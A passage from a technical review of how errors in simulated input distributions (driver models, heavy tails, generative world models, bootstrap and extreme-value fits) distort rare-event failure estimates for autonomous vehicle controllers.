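O'Kelly and colleagues trained their simulated human drivers on NGSim, a set of motorway traffic videos from the US Department of Transportation. They used generative adversarial imitation learning, in which two networks train against each other. The discriminator receives a state and an action and estimates the probability D that the pair came from real data. The generator, which is the simulated driver, receives the state and produces an action. Its reward is −log(1 − D), which rises as its driving becomes harder to distinguish from the recordings.

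The generator has two hidden layers, with 200 and 100 neurons. It outputs the mean and variance of two normal distributions, one for the throttle and one for the steering, and the simulator draws the action from them. Connecting the second layer's 100 neurons to the four outputs takes 400 weights and four offsets, which accounts for the 404 numbers in the input.

To obtain many different drivers, the researchers trained an ensemble of generators and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to their weights. They had fewer generators than weights, too few to determine a covariance matrix directly, so they used the graphical lasso. This method assumes that most pairs of weights are unrelated once the others are known. Each run draws one set of weights from the fitted distribution.

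The result probably doesn't represent a population of drivers. Every generator imitates the whole dataset, so differences between generators come largely from chance in training. O'Kelly and colleagues themselves compare the approach to a bootstrap method for uncertainty in network weights. With unlimited data and perfect training, the generators would all drive alike, even though real drivers differ. Poor training would make the generators differ a lot, but for reasons unrelated to differences between people.

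The same draw also sets the behaviour of all five other cars. Suppose 1% of draws give a reckless driver. The simulation then overstates the chance of a crash that requires two particular neighbours to be reckless, because both are reckless in 1% of runs instead of the 0.01% that independent draws would give. It understates the chance of a crash that requires any one of the five to be reckless, because this happens in 1% of runs instead of 4.9%.

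The model also omits lapses of attention. The weights stay fixed for the whole run, and the remaining randomness is fresh noise in throttle and steering. Neither reproduces the behavior of a driver who is careful for a minute and then looks at a phone for three seconds.

Earlier researchers compared this type of simulated driver with the NGSim recordings and found realistic speeds, accelerations, lane-change rates and hard-braking rates. But these are mostly averages over ordinary traffic, so matching them is little evidence that the model is accurate for very rare drivers, such as one in a million. A more realistic model of a population of drivers would give each recorded driver a variable for driving style, fit the distribution of that variable across drivers, and draw a separate value for each simulated car.

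In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) call learning the distribution of normal traffic a challenging open problem. They used the same driver-modelling method to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, and estimated one failure every 1,250 miles. OpenPilot had by then driven more than 10 million miles on real roads. At the estimated rate it would have failed about 8,000 times, but the public record contained hardly any incidents. The simulated traffic may have been too dangerous, or the human drivers who supervise the system may have prevented the failures. The mileage alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

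### Heavy tails

Many rare inputs are extreme values, such as a very large sensor error or a very strong gust, which standard deep generative models are known to represent poorly. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) defines a quantity Z as heavy-tailed if the mean of exp(λZ) is infinite for every λ > 0, which means the probability of large values falls more slowly than exponentially. The Student t distribution is heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

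Jaini and colleagues proved in 2020 that a Lipschitz map cannot turn light tails into heavy ones. A map T is Lipschitz if it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor L. For normal noise the proof is short. T(Z) is at most |T(0)| + L|Z|, so

E[exp(λT(Z))] ≤ exp(λ|T(0)|) · E[exp(λL|Z|)],

and the right-hand side is finite.

For example, to turn a standard normal distribution into a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the map has to send 3 to about 9, 4 to about 33 and 5 to about 157. The stretching keeps growing, so no fixed bound L on it is enough.

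*Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) points out that networks made of linear layers and the usual activation functions are Lipschitz, and standard flows consist of such parts. *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) says diffusion models have the same limit because each denoising step is Lipschitz, which makes the finished sample a Lipschitz function of all the noise.

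Developers can start from heavy-tailed noise or use a map that stretches without limit. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (2024) used Student t noise and reported better extremes on weather data. But when a flow mixes variables that start from heavy-tailed noise, the heaviest tail spreads to every variable it mixes with, as *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025) explains. A model that has learned that extreme gaps between cars are common could then make extreme speeds too common.

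Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, question whether the first remedy works when data are limited. They compared each heavy-tailed model with a control whose network outputs only zeros. On synthetic data with 150 dimensions, the model with Student t noise hardly differed from its control, so its heavy tails came from the noise and not from learning. In a safety test, such a model could generate extreme inputs about as often as they really occur, but in the wrong circumstances. The heavy-tailed models did learn the tail of one-dimensional wildfire data from the same number of training examples, 25,000.

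*Radial Tail Repair* (2026) proposes a way to correct a generator's tails without retraining. The method fits one Pareto distribution to the largest real values and another to the largest generated ones, then stretches the generated extremes until the two tails match. It keeps the direction of each extreme, so it corrects how large the extremes are but not which inputs are extreme together. It greatly improved the tails of ordinary diffusion models on the synthetic data but sometimes overcorrected on the wildfire data. Because the stretching is a fixed function of the generated sample, a tester who steers the noise could add this step to the generator without changing the weights.

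Before the repair, the ordinary diffusion models were reasonably accurate up to the level that one draw in 10,000 exceeds. Beyond that level, they generated values too rarely, increasingly so for larger values. Only two or three of the 25,000 training examples exceed that level for any one variable, so the models failed roughly where training data became scarce.

For traffic, the shortage of extreme values in the training data probably matters more than the theorem. Brakes and engines have physical limits, so many driving inputs cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. A flow can also imitate a heavy tail over any finite range if its stretching factor is large enough, but it can't learn how often values occur when they hardly appear in its training data. Where tails are heavy, learning can also become harder. Yu and Yu (2026), in *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets*, prove that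 when tails fall off only as a power of the value, the best achievable accuracy of the learned score depends on that power.

### High likelihood for inputs the model never generates

Even an exact likelihood can mislead a tester who uses it to judge a single input. The best-known example is a flow trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The flow gives higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, even though it never generates house numbers. Kim and colleagues calculate from published results that the house number has the higher likelihood in about 94% of pairs.

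Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, resolve the contradiction by separating density from probability. Probability is density times volume, so a thin enough region can have very high density and almost no probability. Their example mixes two normal distributions in three dimensions. The main one, with weight 1 − δ, is a flat sheet of width σ and thickness ε, and the other, with a tiny weight δ, is a thread of length σ and thickness ε. The density is higher at the centre of the thread than at the centre of the sheet whenever ε < σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁷, it is ten times higher, although only one in a million draws from the model comes from the thread.

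In high dimensions, a model can also give its highest density to inputs that its sampler never produces. If an input consists of 428 independent standard normal numbers, the density is highest where all of them are zero. It is about e²¹⁴ times the density of a typical draw there, yet the sampler will never produce anything close to that point. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that this mismatch explains why deep generative models can assign higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution inputs than to their training data. They therefore test whether an input's likelihood is typical instead of whether it is high.

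None of this biases an importance-sampling estimate, because P0(F) is a total probability and a thin spike adds almost nothing to it. Problems arise when a method uses the density at a single point. A search for the most likely failure may return an unnaturally simple scene that never occurs, and a Markov chain can stay on a spike for a long time. A tester who uses low likelihood to flag inputs unlike the model's training data may also miss the strangest inputs. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review article, warns that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee that anomalies can be detected.

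The problem seems to be much smaller for inputs that are short lists of numbers. Kim and colleagues tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 variables, and hardly ever found misleading likelihoods. On average, the flow detected anomalies better than any of the 13 other methods. They counted a failure only if most other detectors did clearly better, so their count leaves out cases where every method did badly. Still, the results suggest that a density over the positions and speeds of six cars is more trustworthy than one over camera images.

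Results for extreme weather are less encouraging. On one day in March 2022, temperatures in part of Antarctica reached 39°C above normal. Manshausen and colleagues trained a diffusion model on Antarctic surface temperatures and computed the likelihood of that day. The likelihood was typical for the time of year, and across the dataset, more extreme temperatures did not have lower likelihoods.

### Driving world models

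A driving world model generates the scene around a car, often as video, and changes it in response to what the car does. According to Gasgoo, Baidu wants its version, Apollo World, to simulate complete trips that obey physics.

The company has good reason to want such a simulator. It says each new version of its driving model must complete more than 700,000 km of road testing with a safety operator, without a dangerous situation, before it carries passengers. By the 3/N rule, driving that far without a dangerous situation shows only that they occur less than once every 233,000 km.

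A reactive, physically correct world model would meet the requirement that replayed recordings violate. But a model could have all the qualities Baidu asks for and still produce children running into the road 100 times too often. Estimating a failure probability requires knowing how often a scene occurs, as well as simulating realistically what happens in it.

Engineers often use world models to create scenes on request. Waymo's world model and Nvidia's Cosmos models can also generate driving scenes to order, from a text prompt or a layout of the road. If r stands for the kind of scene requested, the failure probability is

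P0(F) = Σ_r P(r) · P0(F | r).

The world model can help estimate P0(F | r), the share of such scenes in which the controller fails. The frequency P(r) must come from another source, such as fleet logs. Suppose a child runs out in front of a car once every 100,000 km, and the controller fails in 2% of the generated versions of that scene. Such scenes then add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per kilometre to the risk. At that rate, Baidu's robotaxis, which have driven more than 350 million km, would have met about 3,500 such children, enough to measure the frequency well. If a kind of scene has never occurred in those logs, they provide only an upper bound on its frequency, about one per 117 million km.

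A tester could instead let the world model run without requests and steer its noise, which would give a failure probability under the model's own mix of scenes. That mix depends on the training data. If developers select unusual clips for training, as they have good reason to do, the model will generate unusual scenes more often than they occur on the road.

Manshausen and colleagues at Nvidia compared such frequencies with a real record, though for weather rather than driving. After they averaged the network's weights, their model produced September cyclones near Miami about as often as the historical record shows for 1980 to 2018. The model had trained partly on that record, so the agreement shows that it reproduced a frequency in its training data, but does not show that it could predict the frequency of events missing from that data.

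## How errors in the input model change the estimated risk

Suppose the simulator is exact and the tester has run enough simulations to know the model risk P0(F) precisely. Any remaining error comes from the input model, and a short calculation gives its size. Let p(x) be the likelihood of an input under the real operating distribution P, and p0(x) its likelihood under the model. Then

P0(F) = ∫_F p0(x) dx = ∫_F [p0(x)/p(x)] · p(x) dx.

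Now divide both sides by the real risk P(F). Since p(x)/P(F) is the density of inputs among real failures,

P0(F)/P(F) = average of p0(X)/p(X) over real failures X.

If real failures are on average a tenth as likely under the model as they are on the road, the model risk is a tenth of the real risk. The model's accuracy on inputs that the controller handles safely does not affect this ratio.

The identity requires P0 to have a density relative to P, which means the model must not generate failures that can never happen in reality. If it does, their probability adds to the model risk. The identity still holds when the model omits real failures. Their ratio is zero, which lowers the average.

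Because the result is an average, errors can cancel. Suppose 90% of real failures are cut-ins, which the model makes ten times too rare, and 10% happen in heavy rain, which it makes five times too common. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59, so the model risk is only 41% too low.

A large underestimate requires errors on more of the real failures than a large overestimate does. The ratio of an input's probability under the model to its real probability can't be below zero, so omitting a cause of 10% of real failures lowers the model risk by only 10%. The model risk can be ten times too low only if the model makes the inputs of at least nine in ten real failures too rare. But making the inputs of just 1% of real failures about 1,000 times too common is enough to make the model risk ten times too high.

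### Why a good overall fit is weak evidence

The usual measures of fit compare P0 with P over all inputs. One of them is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It bounds the error directly:

|P0(F) − P(F)| ≤ total variation distance.

The bound limits the absolute error, so it is nearly useless for rare failures. If the distance is 0.0001, an excellent fit by most standards, and the model risk is 10⁻⁶, the real risk could be anything from zero to 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. To guarantee the risk to within 50%, the distance would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁷.

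Relative entropy, also called the KL divergence, is almost blind to rare failures, as the example of abrupt cut-ins showed. Suppose the real risk is 10⁻⁶ and the model gives the failure set a hundredth of that, with everything else in the right proportions. The divergence of the model from reality is then

10⁻⁶ · ln 100 + (1 − 10⁻⁶) · ln[(1 − 10⁻⁶)/(1 − 10⁻⁸)] ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ nats.

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. A developer comparing two generative models would treat a difference of a few millionths of a nat per run as noise.

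The wrong model can even score higher in this comparison. It gives too little probability to the failure set and slightly too much to ordinary inputs, so every ordinary run has a slightly higher likelihood under it than under the true distribution. A test set of 100,000 real runs has a 90% chance of containing no inputs from the failure set, and in that case the wrong model has the higher average log-likelihood.

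Choosing another score does not remove the problem. A proper scoring rule grades predicted distributions so that the true distribution gets the best score on average, and log-likelihood is one example. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that such rules can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in tail behaviour. For example, if a modeller replaces one part in a billion of a normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one, the average score hardly changes, but the heavy-tailed component determines the mixture's tail far enough out.

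Their theorem concerns the limiting shape of the tail. The probability of a fixed failure set is easier to evaluate, because it is an average of ones and zeros and a tester can design a score for it. The score still needs data from the failure set, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can take large samples even when a suitable score exists.

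### A 10% error in the spread

In the example with one standard normal input and failure when the input exceeds 5, the real risk is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The table gives the model risk when the input model is also normal but has the wrong standard deviation.

| Standard deviation in the model | Model risk | Model risk ÷ real risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1/21 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
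| 1.01 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.29 |
| 1.10 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6 |

The error comes from the tail, where the ratio of the model's density to the real density is large. When the model's standard deviation is 1.1, this ratio is 0.91 at x = 0, which is a small difference, but it rises to 8 at x = 5 and 21 at x = 6. Its average over real failures is 9.6.

The sensitivity grows as failures get rarer. If the controller failed above 3 instead of 5, the same 10% overstatement would multiply the estimated risk by only 2.4. A safer controller therefore needs both more simulation and a more accurate input model. In the MountainCar test, a random starting velocity with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised the risk from a proven zero to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

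When a parameter of the model changes slightly, the change in the logarithm of the risk equals the average change in log p0(x) over the failures. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) starts from this differential version of the identity. For a standard normal distribution, the derivative of log p0(x) with respect to the standard deviation is x² − 1. If failures are values above 5, the average of this derivative over failures is 25.9, so a 1% error in the standard deviation changes the risk by roughly a quarter.

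Dupuis and colleagues also show why a standard bound on sensitivity is too loose here. The bound uses the Fisher information, which measures how much information an average observation provides about a parameter. As failures become rarer, the bound grows in proportion to one over the square root of the failure probability. In this example it is about 2,600, a hundred times the true sensitivity.

Even a tester who knows that the input is normally distributed has to estimate its mean and standard deviation from data. In *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019) ran this same example. They fitted a normal distribution to a set of observations, estimated the risk by importance sampling, and checked how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

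They compared the usual interval, which includes only sampling error, with one from the bootstrap. The bootstrap generates many new datasets of the same size, refits the model to each, and uses the spread of the resulting risk estimates as the interval. The tester can reweight the existing runs instead of running new simulations.

| Observations used to fit the model | Usual interval contains the truth | Bootstrap interval contains the truth | Average width of bootstrap interval |
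|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 94% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 6% | 94% | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 | 19% | 95% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

With 10,000 observations, the usual interval extends about 5% either side of the estimate and misses the true risk four times out of five. The bootstrap interval is reliable, but with 100 observations its width is nearly fifty times the true risk. Reducing the relative error from fitting the input model to 10% takes about 36,000 observations, according to the standard large-sample formula. The importance sampler needs only 570 simulated runs for a 10% relative error from sampling, so in this example the amount of real data limits precision more than the number of simulated runs does.

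Huang, Arief and colleagues then estimated how often a car crashes when another vehicle changes lanes in front of it. They fitted exponential distributions to the inverse of the gap and the inverse of the time-to-collision, using 12,304 recorded lane changes at about 30 metres per second. Including the uncertainty of the fit raised the upper limit on the crash probability modestly, by a factor of about 1.5. However, the bootstrap refits exponential distributions every time, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the two quantities follow some other distribution.

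### Errors that build up along a trajectory

When the simulator draws new random choices at every time step, the density ratio p0(x)/p(x) for a run is a product with one factor per step. If the model makes each choice in every failing run 1% too likely, then over 500 steps it overestimates the risk by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If it makes each choice 1% too unlikely, it underestimates the risk by a factor of about 150. Errors of 1% in random directions mostly cancel, and typically change the product by only about 25%.

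Errors in a consistent direction are easy to produce. Suppose 500 small, independent, normally distributed disturbances push a car sideways, and it leaves the road when their total is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its mean. The probability that it leaves the road is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. If the model sets the mean of every disturbance too high by one-twentieth of its standard deviation, the mean of the total is too high by 1.1 of its own standard deviations. The risk under the model is then 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 140 times the real one.

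A modeller could detect that offset with a couple of thousand recorded steps, provided the steps came from the right situations. In traffic, the errors that matter are those in the states that lead up to a crash, and ordinary recordings contain few such states. A driver model may match the average braking in a whole dataset and still brake slightly too early whenever the gap is short.

### When the data contain no tail

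So far the model has had the right general shape. Errors also occur when the model is accurate over the range of the data but gives no probability to values beyond it. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, study this for a simple failure, where the sum of n independent inputs with the same distribution exceeds a limit. They cut off each input's distribution at a level u, spread the lost probability over the rest, and compare the resulting failure probability with the true one.

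The answer depends on whether the inputs have heavy or light tails. Let μ be the mean of each input, and let failure mean that the sum of the n inputs exceeds nb, for a fixed b > μ. Failure then requires the sum to exceed its expected value by more than n(b − μ).

- **Heavy tails.** The probability of exceeding x falls like a power x^(−α), with α above 2. If the cut-off is no higher than about n(b − μ)/√(log n), the truncated model loses practically the whole failure probability as n grows. The error becomes negligible if the cut-off grows faster than some power of n(b − μ) greater than one.
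- **Light tails.** The probability of large values falls at least exponentially fast. Under mild conditions, the error becomes negligible if the cut-off grows like a suitable multiple of log n.

The difference comes from how such sums get large. Suppose 100 inputs have to add up to 100 more than expected. With heavy tails, this most likely happens because one input is about 100 above its expected value while the other 99 are ordinary. Huang, Lam and Liu call this the big jump. A model without the far tail cannot produce the jump, so it misses nearly all the failures. With light tails, the sum most likely gets this large because all 100 inputs are about 1 above their expected values, and values of that size are common in the data.

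In a test where the true failure probability was about 10⁻⁵, each input's distribution was truncated at the level the input exceeds once in a thousand draws. Truncation removed nearly all the estimated risk when the inputs had heavy-tailed Student t distributions with 2.5 or 4 degrees of freedom, and about a third of it with ten normal inputs.

Truncating the input distributions can cause large errors even when their tails are light. Huang and Lam (2019) summed 20 or 30 inputs with tails ranging from exponential to moderately heavy in *On the Impacts of Tail Model Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, an earlier version of the work. Removing the top 1% of each input's distribution reduced the estimate by more than a factor of ten in almost every case, including the exponential one.

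A tester who draws inputs directly from recorded data also cuts off the input distribution at the largest observation. For heavy-tailed inputs, Huang, Lam and Liu conclude that the number of observations should be well above the number of inputs divided by the failure probability. With ten inputs and a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, that is more than a million observations. For exponential inputs, their rough formula gives about 330. They describe these calculations as intuitive rather than fully rigorous, but their experiments support them. Heavy-tailed inputs needed about a million observations to do as well as light-tailed inputs did with a thousand.

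The heavy-tailed case requires well over n/p recorded inputs, where n is the number of inputs per run and p is the failure probability. Real runs with n/p inputs in total would produce one failure on average, so a tester who needs that much data could have run the controller in those real situations and counted the failures. The recordings still have the advantage that the tester can reuse them for the next controller.

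Input distributions can lead to underestimates of the risk even if their tails don't follow a power law. The log-normal distribution has a lighter tail than any power law, but in one comparison it led to worse underestimates than a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail.

### Confidence intervals when the tail is missing

A cautious tester might accept a poor estimate if its confidence interval showed how uncertain it was. Bootstrap intervals do this when the inputs have light tails. Huang and Lam resampled the observed values, without fitting a distribution, to estimate a failure probability of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a sum of normal inputs. The intervals contained the true value in at least 90% of trials, even with only 100 observations, but they were extremely wide. Their average width was 0.4 with 100 observations and still nine times the true probability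 with 5,000.

It gives no warning when the tails are heavy. With a sum of generalized Pareto inputs and a failure probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, the nominal 95% intervals performed as follows.

| Observations | Intervals that contained the truth | Intervals of zero width (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 97 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 80 |
| 10,000,000 | 4% | 3 |

An interval of zero width means all the resampled datasets produced the same estimate. Resampling can only repeat values already in the data, so if the big jump has not happened yet, none of the resampled datasets contains it.

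Extreme value theory can extend the tail beyond the data. For a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has one parameter for scale and one for the heaviness of the tail. Huang, Lam and Liu fitted this distribution to the largest observations in each bootstrap sample. The inputs followed a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, and the failure probability was 5.7 × 10⁻⁸. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true probability when they fitted the tail by maximum likelihood.

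| Part of the data used for the tail | 10,000 observations | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 5% | 90% | 27% | 0% |
| Largest 1% | 90% | 77% | 80% |
| Largest 0.5% | 87% | 90% | 97% |

This is much better than the plain bootstrap, but the results in the top row get worse as the data increase. The largest 5% of a Student t distribution is only approximately generalized Pareto. With little data, the interval is wide enough to include the true probability despite this error, but it narrows around a slightly wrong tail shape as the data increase, and with a million observations it missed the true probability in all 30 trials. The largest 0.5% fits the approximation better. Even so, the average width of the interval is about 1,000 times the true probability with 10,000 observations, and still 2.5 times with a million.

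The tester has to choose the threshold without knowing the right answer, so a narrow interval may reflect either a good fit or a bad threshold. Huang, Lam and Liu recommend first estimating how heavy the tail is. In their tests with 10,000 observations, the moment estimator, a standard method, separated heavy tails from light ones but could not reliably rank the heavy tails by how heavy they were. If the tail looks heavy and no more data are available, they advise treating the estimated risk as possibly far too low.

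### How much data it takes to learn a tail

A tester who knows the family of the distribution needs far less data. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) compares how many observations of a single quantity are needed to estimate the probability that it exceeds a high level. Counting exceedances takes as many observations as plain Monte Carlo. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, or for an exponential or Pareto distribution, the number grows only as the square of the logarithm of one over the probability. The table gives the approximate numbers for a 10% relative error on a probability of one in a million, calculated from the usual large-sample formulas.

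| What the tester assumes | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (counts exceedances) | 100 million |
| Normal, standard deviation known | 2,500 |
| Normal, mean and standard deviation unknown | 30,000 |
| Exponential | 19,000 |
| Pareto, starting point known | 19,000 |
| Generalized Pareto with a tail of x⁻², fitted by maximum likelihood | 110,000 |

The Pareto figure is surprising, because a heavy tail caused the trouble above. The difficulty with heavy tails comes from not knowing the distribution's formula. If the whole distribution follows one known formula, every observation, including the small ones, gives information about the tail.

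Ahn and colleagues doubt that extreme value theory can substitute for that knowledge. With the estimator they chose, fitting a generalized Pareto distribution took more data than plain counting for probabilities of one in a million or higher, even when the data came from that distribution. Maximum likelihood should need far less data, as the last row of the table shows, so part of that result is due to the estimator. Their other experiment is stronger evidence. They used a heavy-tailed distribution that is not exactly generalized Pareto, and even with more than a billion observations, their estimate of a one-in-a-million probability was not within 10% of the true value at any threshold they tried.

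They also give an example of how much the estimate depends on the assumed distribution family. For a dataset with mean 10 and variance 2, a fitted normal distribution gives a probability of 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ of exceeding 16.3. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data gives a probability about 1,000 times higher. The tester's choice between the two affects the estimate more than the number of simulations does.

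### A missing tail and a wrong scale

The result for light tails doesn't contradict the normal example, because the two concern different errors. Normal inputs have very light tails, so by that result the input model should need hardly any information about extreme values. The error in the normal example was a 10% error in the standard deviation, which changed the risk by a factor of 9.6 or 21.

Suppose a system has 100 independent standard normal inputs and fails when their sum exceeds 50. The sum has a standard deviation of 10, so failure is again a five-standard-deviation event, with a probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. In a typical failing run, each input is about half a standard deviation above its mean. If the model cuts off every input at 4 standard deviations, roughly the largest value in 30,000 observations, the estimated failure probability falls by only about 2%. If the model instead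 makes every input's standard deviation 10% too large, the sum's standard deviation is also 10% too large, and the estimated risk is 9.6 times too high, the same factor as for a single input.

Cutting off the far tail leaves the density almost unchanged at the values that occur in failing runs, whereas misfitting the scale changes it slightly at all of those values, and these changes multiply. The theorem for light tails assumes that the model is exactly right below the cut-off, so moderate values must still be fitted precisely even though extreme values need not be observed. Sensitivity to the scale also explains why the bootstrap intervals for normal inputs are very wide, since a small dataset determines the scale only roughly.

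With only one input, no other input can contribute to a failure. The controller fails only when the input is above 5, so a model that cuts the input off at 4 gives an estimated risk of zero, however light the tail.

### Which case a controller's failures resemble

Neither theorem applies directly to a learned controller, because its failures don't come from a sum exceeding a limit. The distinction is still useful, because some failures need one very unusual input and others need many slightly unusual ones.

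The simulated rockets are probably closer to the second kind, since wind acts on them throughout a 20-second descent and a run of moderately bad gusts can push them off the pad. The commercial lorry's crashes also came from accumulation, happening only when its position errors pointed left for many steps in a row. For failures like these, the model has to be right about the size of ordinary disturbances and, above all, how long they persist. The theorems assume independent inputs. A misaligned sensor breaks that assumption because its single fault affects every step, much like a big jump.

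Failures of the first kind include a driver who falls asleep, a sensor that returns nonsense for a second, and a load that drops off a truck. If such an event happens once in a million kilometres and the recordings cover 100,000, the dataset most likely does not include it. The model then underestimates the risk, just as a model with a truncated heavy tail does, even though most driving quantities have physical limits. The bootstrap also fails, because it resamples the same recordings.

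In traffic, the first kind of input modelling error probably matters for crashes that start with someone's gross mistake, and the second kind for crashes that start in dense but ordinary driving. Serious crashes often start with a gross mistake, so testers should be cautious about relying on the light-tailed result.

Simulated failures can hint at which case applies. If every input in a failing run is within the range of the recordings and only the combination is unusual, the failure resembles the light-tailed case. If one input is at the edge of the recorded range, it resembles the heavy-tailed case. This check can miss the heavy-tailed case, because a model without big jumps cannot generate the failures they cause. Limits on the search can also exclude those failures. The proposal distribution that O'Kelly and colleagues learned for the motorway made many moderate changes at once, but the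 search limits ruled out drastic ones. To find out whether single extreme events matter, the tester has to add some deliberately and check whether the controller fails.

### Finding failures and ranking controllers

Defenders of simulation often reply that its absolute risk estimates matter less than its other uses. Even with a wrong input model, simulation may find failures for engineers to fix and may show which of two controllers is safer.

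The claim about finding failures is often right, because whether a controller fails on an input does not depend on how likely the input is. In the normal example, a tester whose model has a standard deviation of 0.9 underestimates the risk 21-fold. But if the tester draws inputs from a normal distribution centred on 5, about half of them fail, as they would with the correct model, and only the weights differ.

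The input model P0 influences where an adaptive search samples, since most methods target failures that are likely under P0. If P0 makes one kind of failure far too rare, the search may use all its runs on another kind. P0 also influences what engineers do with the results. O'Kelly and colleagues propose ranking the dangerous situations by their likelihood under P0 to decide which to fix first, so errors in P0 can put them in the wrong order.

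The claim about comparing controllers is less secure. It would hold if the model error multiplied every controller's risk by the same factor, but by the identity, each controller's factor is an average over its own real failures. Controllers that fail in different situations can therefore have very different factors. Suppose controllers A and B both fail on certain icy bends, A also fails on some abrupt cut-ins, and B also fails on some stationary vehicles. The table lists failures per million runs for a model that makes both ice and stationary vehicles ten times too rare.

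| Cause of failure | A, in the model | B, in the model | A, on the road | B, on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy bend | 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Abrupt cut-in | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stationary vehicle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 34 | 40 |

In the simulation B looks clearly safer, with 43% fewer failures, but on the road A is safer. The error about ice is the largest in absolute terms and has no effect on the order, because both controllers fail on the same bends. In general, the difference in risk depends only on the inputs where one controller fails and the other does not:

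P(F_A) − P(F_B) = P(only A fails) − P(only B fails).

If every input that makes controller A fail also makes controller B fail, A is at least as safe as B under any input model. The two rockets may nearly meet this condition, since they differ only in that one has stronger thrusters. Two neural networks with different designs usually do not. One CarRacing agent failed about 2.6 times as often as the other. If real tracks differed from the simulated ones, that order could reverse only if the simulation understated the apparently safer agent's failure rate, relative to the other's, by a factor of more than 2.6. A hundredfold difference in estimated failure rates is therefore much better evidence that one controller is safer than a twofold difference is.

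A developer who simulates fifty versions of a controller and keeps the one with the lowest model risk will tend to pick one whose failures occur on inputs to which the model assigns too low a probability. The same thing can happen gradually over many rounds of improvement, as engineers fix the failures that the simulation produces often and the ones it rarely produces remain.

Experiments with driving software show that changing the simulated traffic can affect one design more than another. nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded drives, scores a planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. The surrounding cars either replay their recorded paths or use the Intelligent Driver Model to react to the tested car.

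*CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained to imitate human driving scored between 85 and 90 in replayed traffic, which they were trained on, but had difficulty adapting to reactive traffic. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored over 92 in both settings. It extends the Intelligent Driver Model, which may give it an advantage in traffic that follows the same equations. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces those equations with a learned diffusion model and reports that the resulting cars behave more realistically and with more variety.

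The nuPlan scores combine several measures and mostly reflect ordinary driving, so they don't show whether a ranking of controllers by crash probability would change with the traffic model. To find out for one-in-a-million failures, a tester would have to repeat the whole rare-event estimate under each traffic model.

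## Worst-case risk when the input model is uncertain

A tester who does not know the operating distribution P can still say which distributions seem possible. Such a collection is an ambiguity set, and the worst-case risk is the highest failure probability that any distribution in it gives:

worst-case risk = max P(F) over all P in the ambiguity set.

The worst-case risk is the highest failure probability under any input distribution in a chosen set. If the set contains the real distribution, the real risk cannot exceed this bound. A larger set is more likely to contain the real distribution but gives a higher bound. Most methods use a ball, the set of all distributions within a chosen distance of the input model P0. The bound depends heavily on the choice of distance measure.

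### A ball of relative entropy

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, call relative entropy, or KL divergence, the most popular choice, because it makes the worst case easy to compute. Let p be the model risk P0(F), and let r be the failure probability under some other distribution P. The divergence of P from P0 splits exactly into

r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − p)] + r·D_fail + (1 − r)·D_pass.

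D_fail is the divergence between the two distributions among failing inputs only, and D_pass is the same among passing inputs. Neither can be negative, and neither helps to raise r. The worst distribution therefore sets both to zero. It keeps the failures in their original proportions, and the passes too, and only shifts probability from passes to failures. For a ball of radius η, the worst-case risk is then the value of r above p that solves

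r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − p)] = η.

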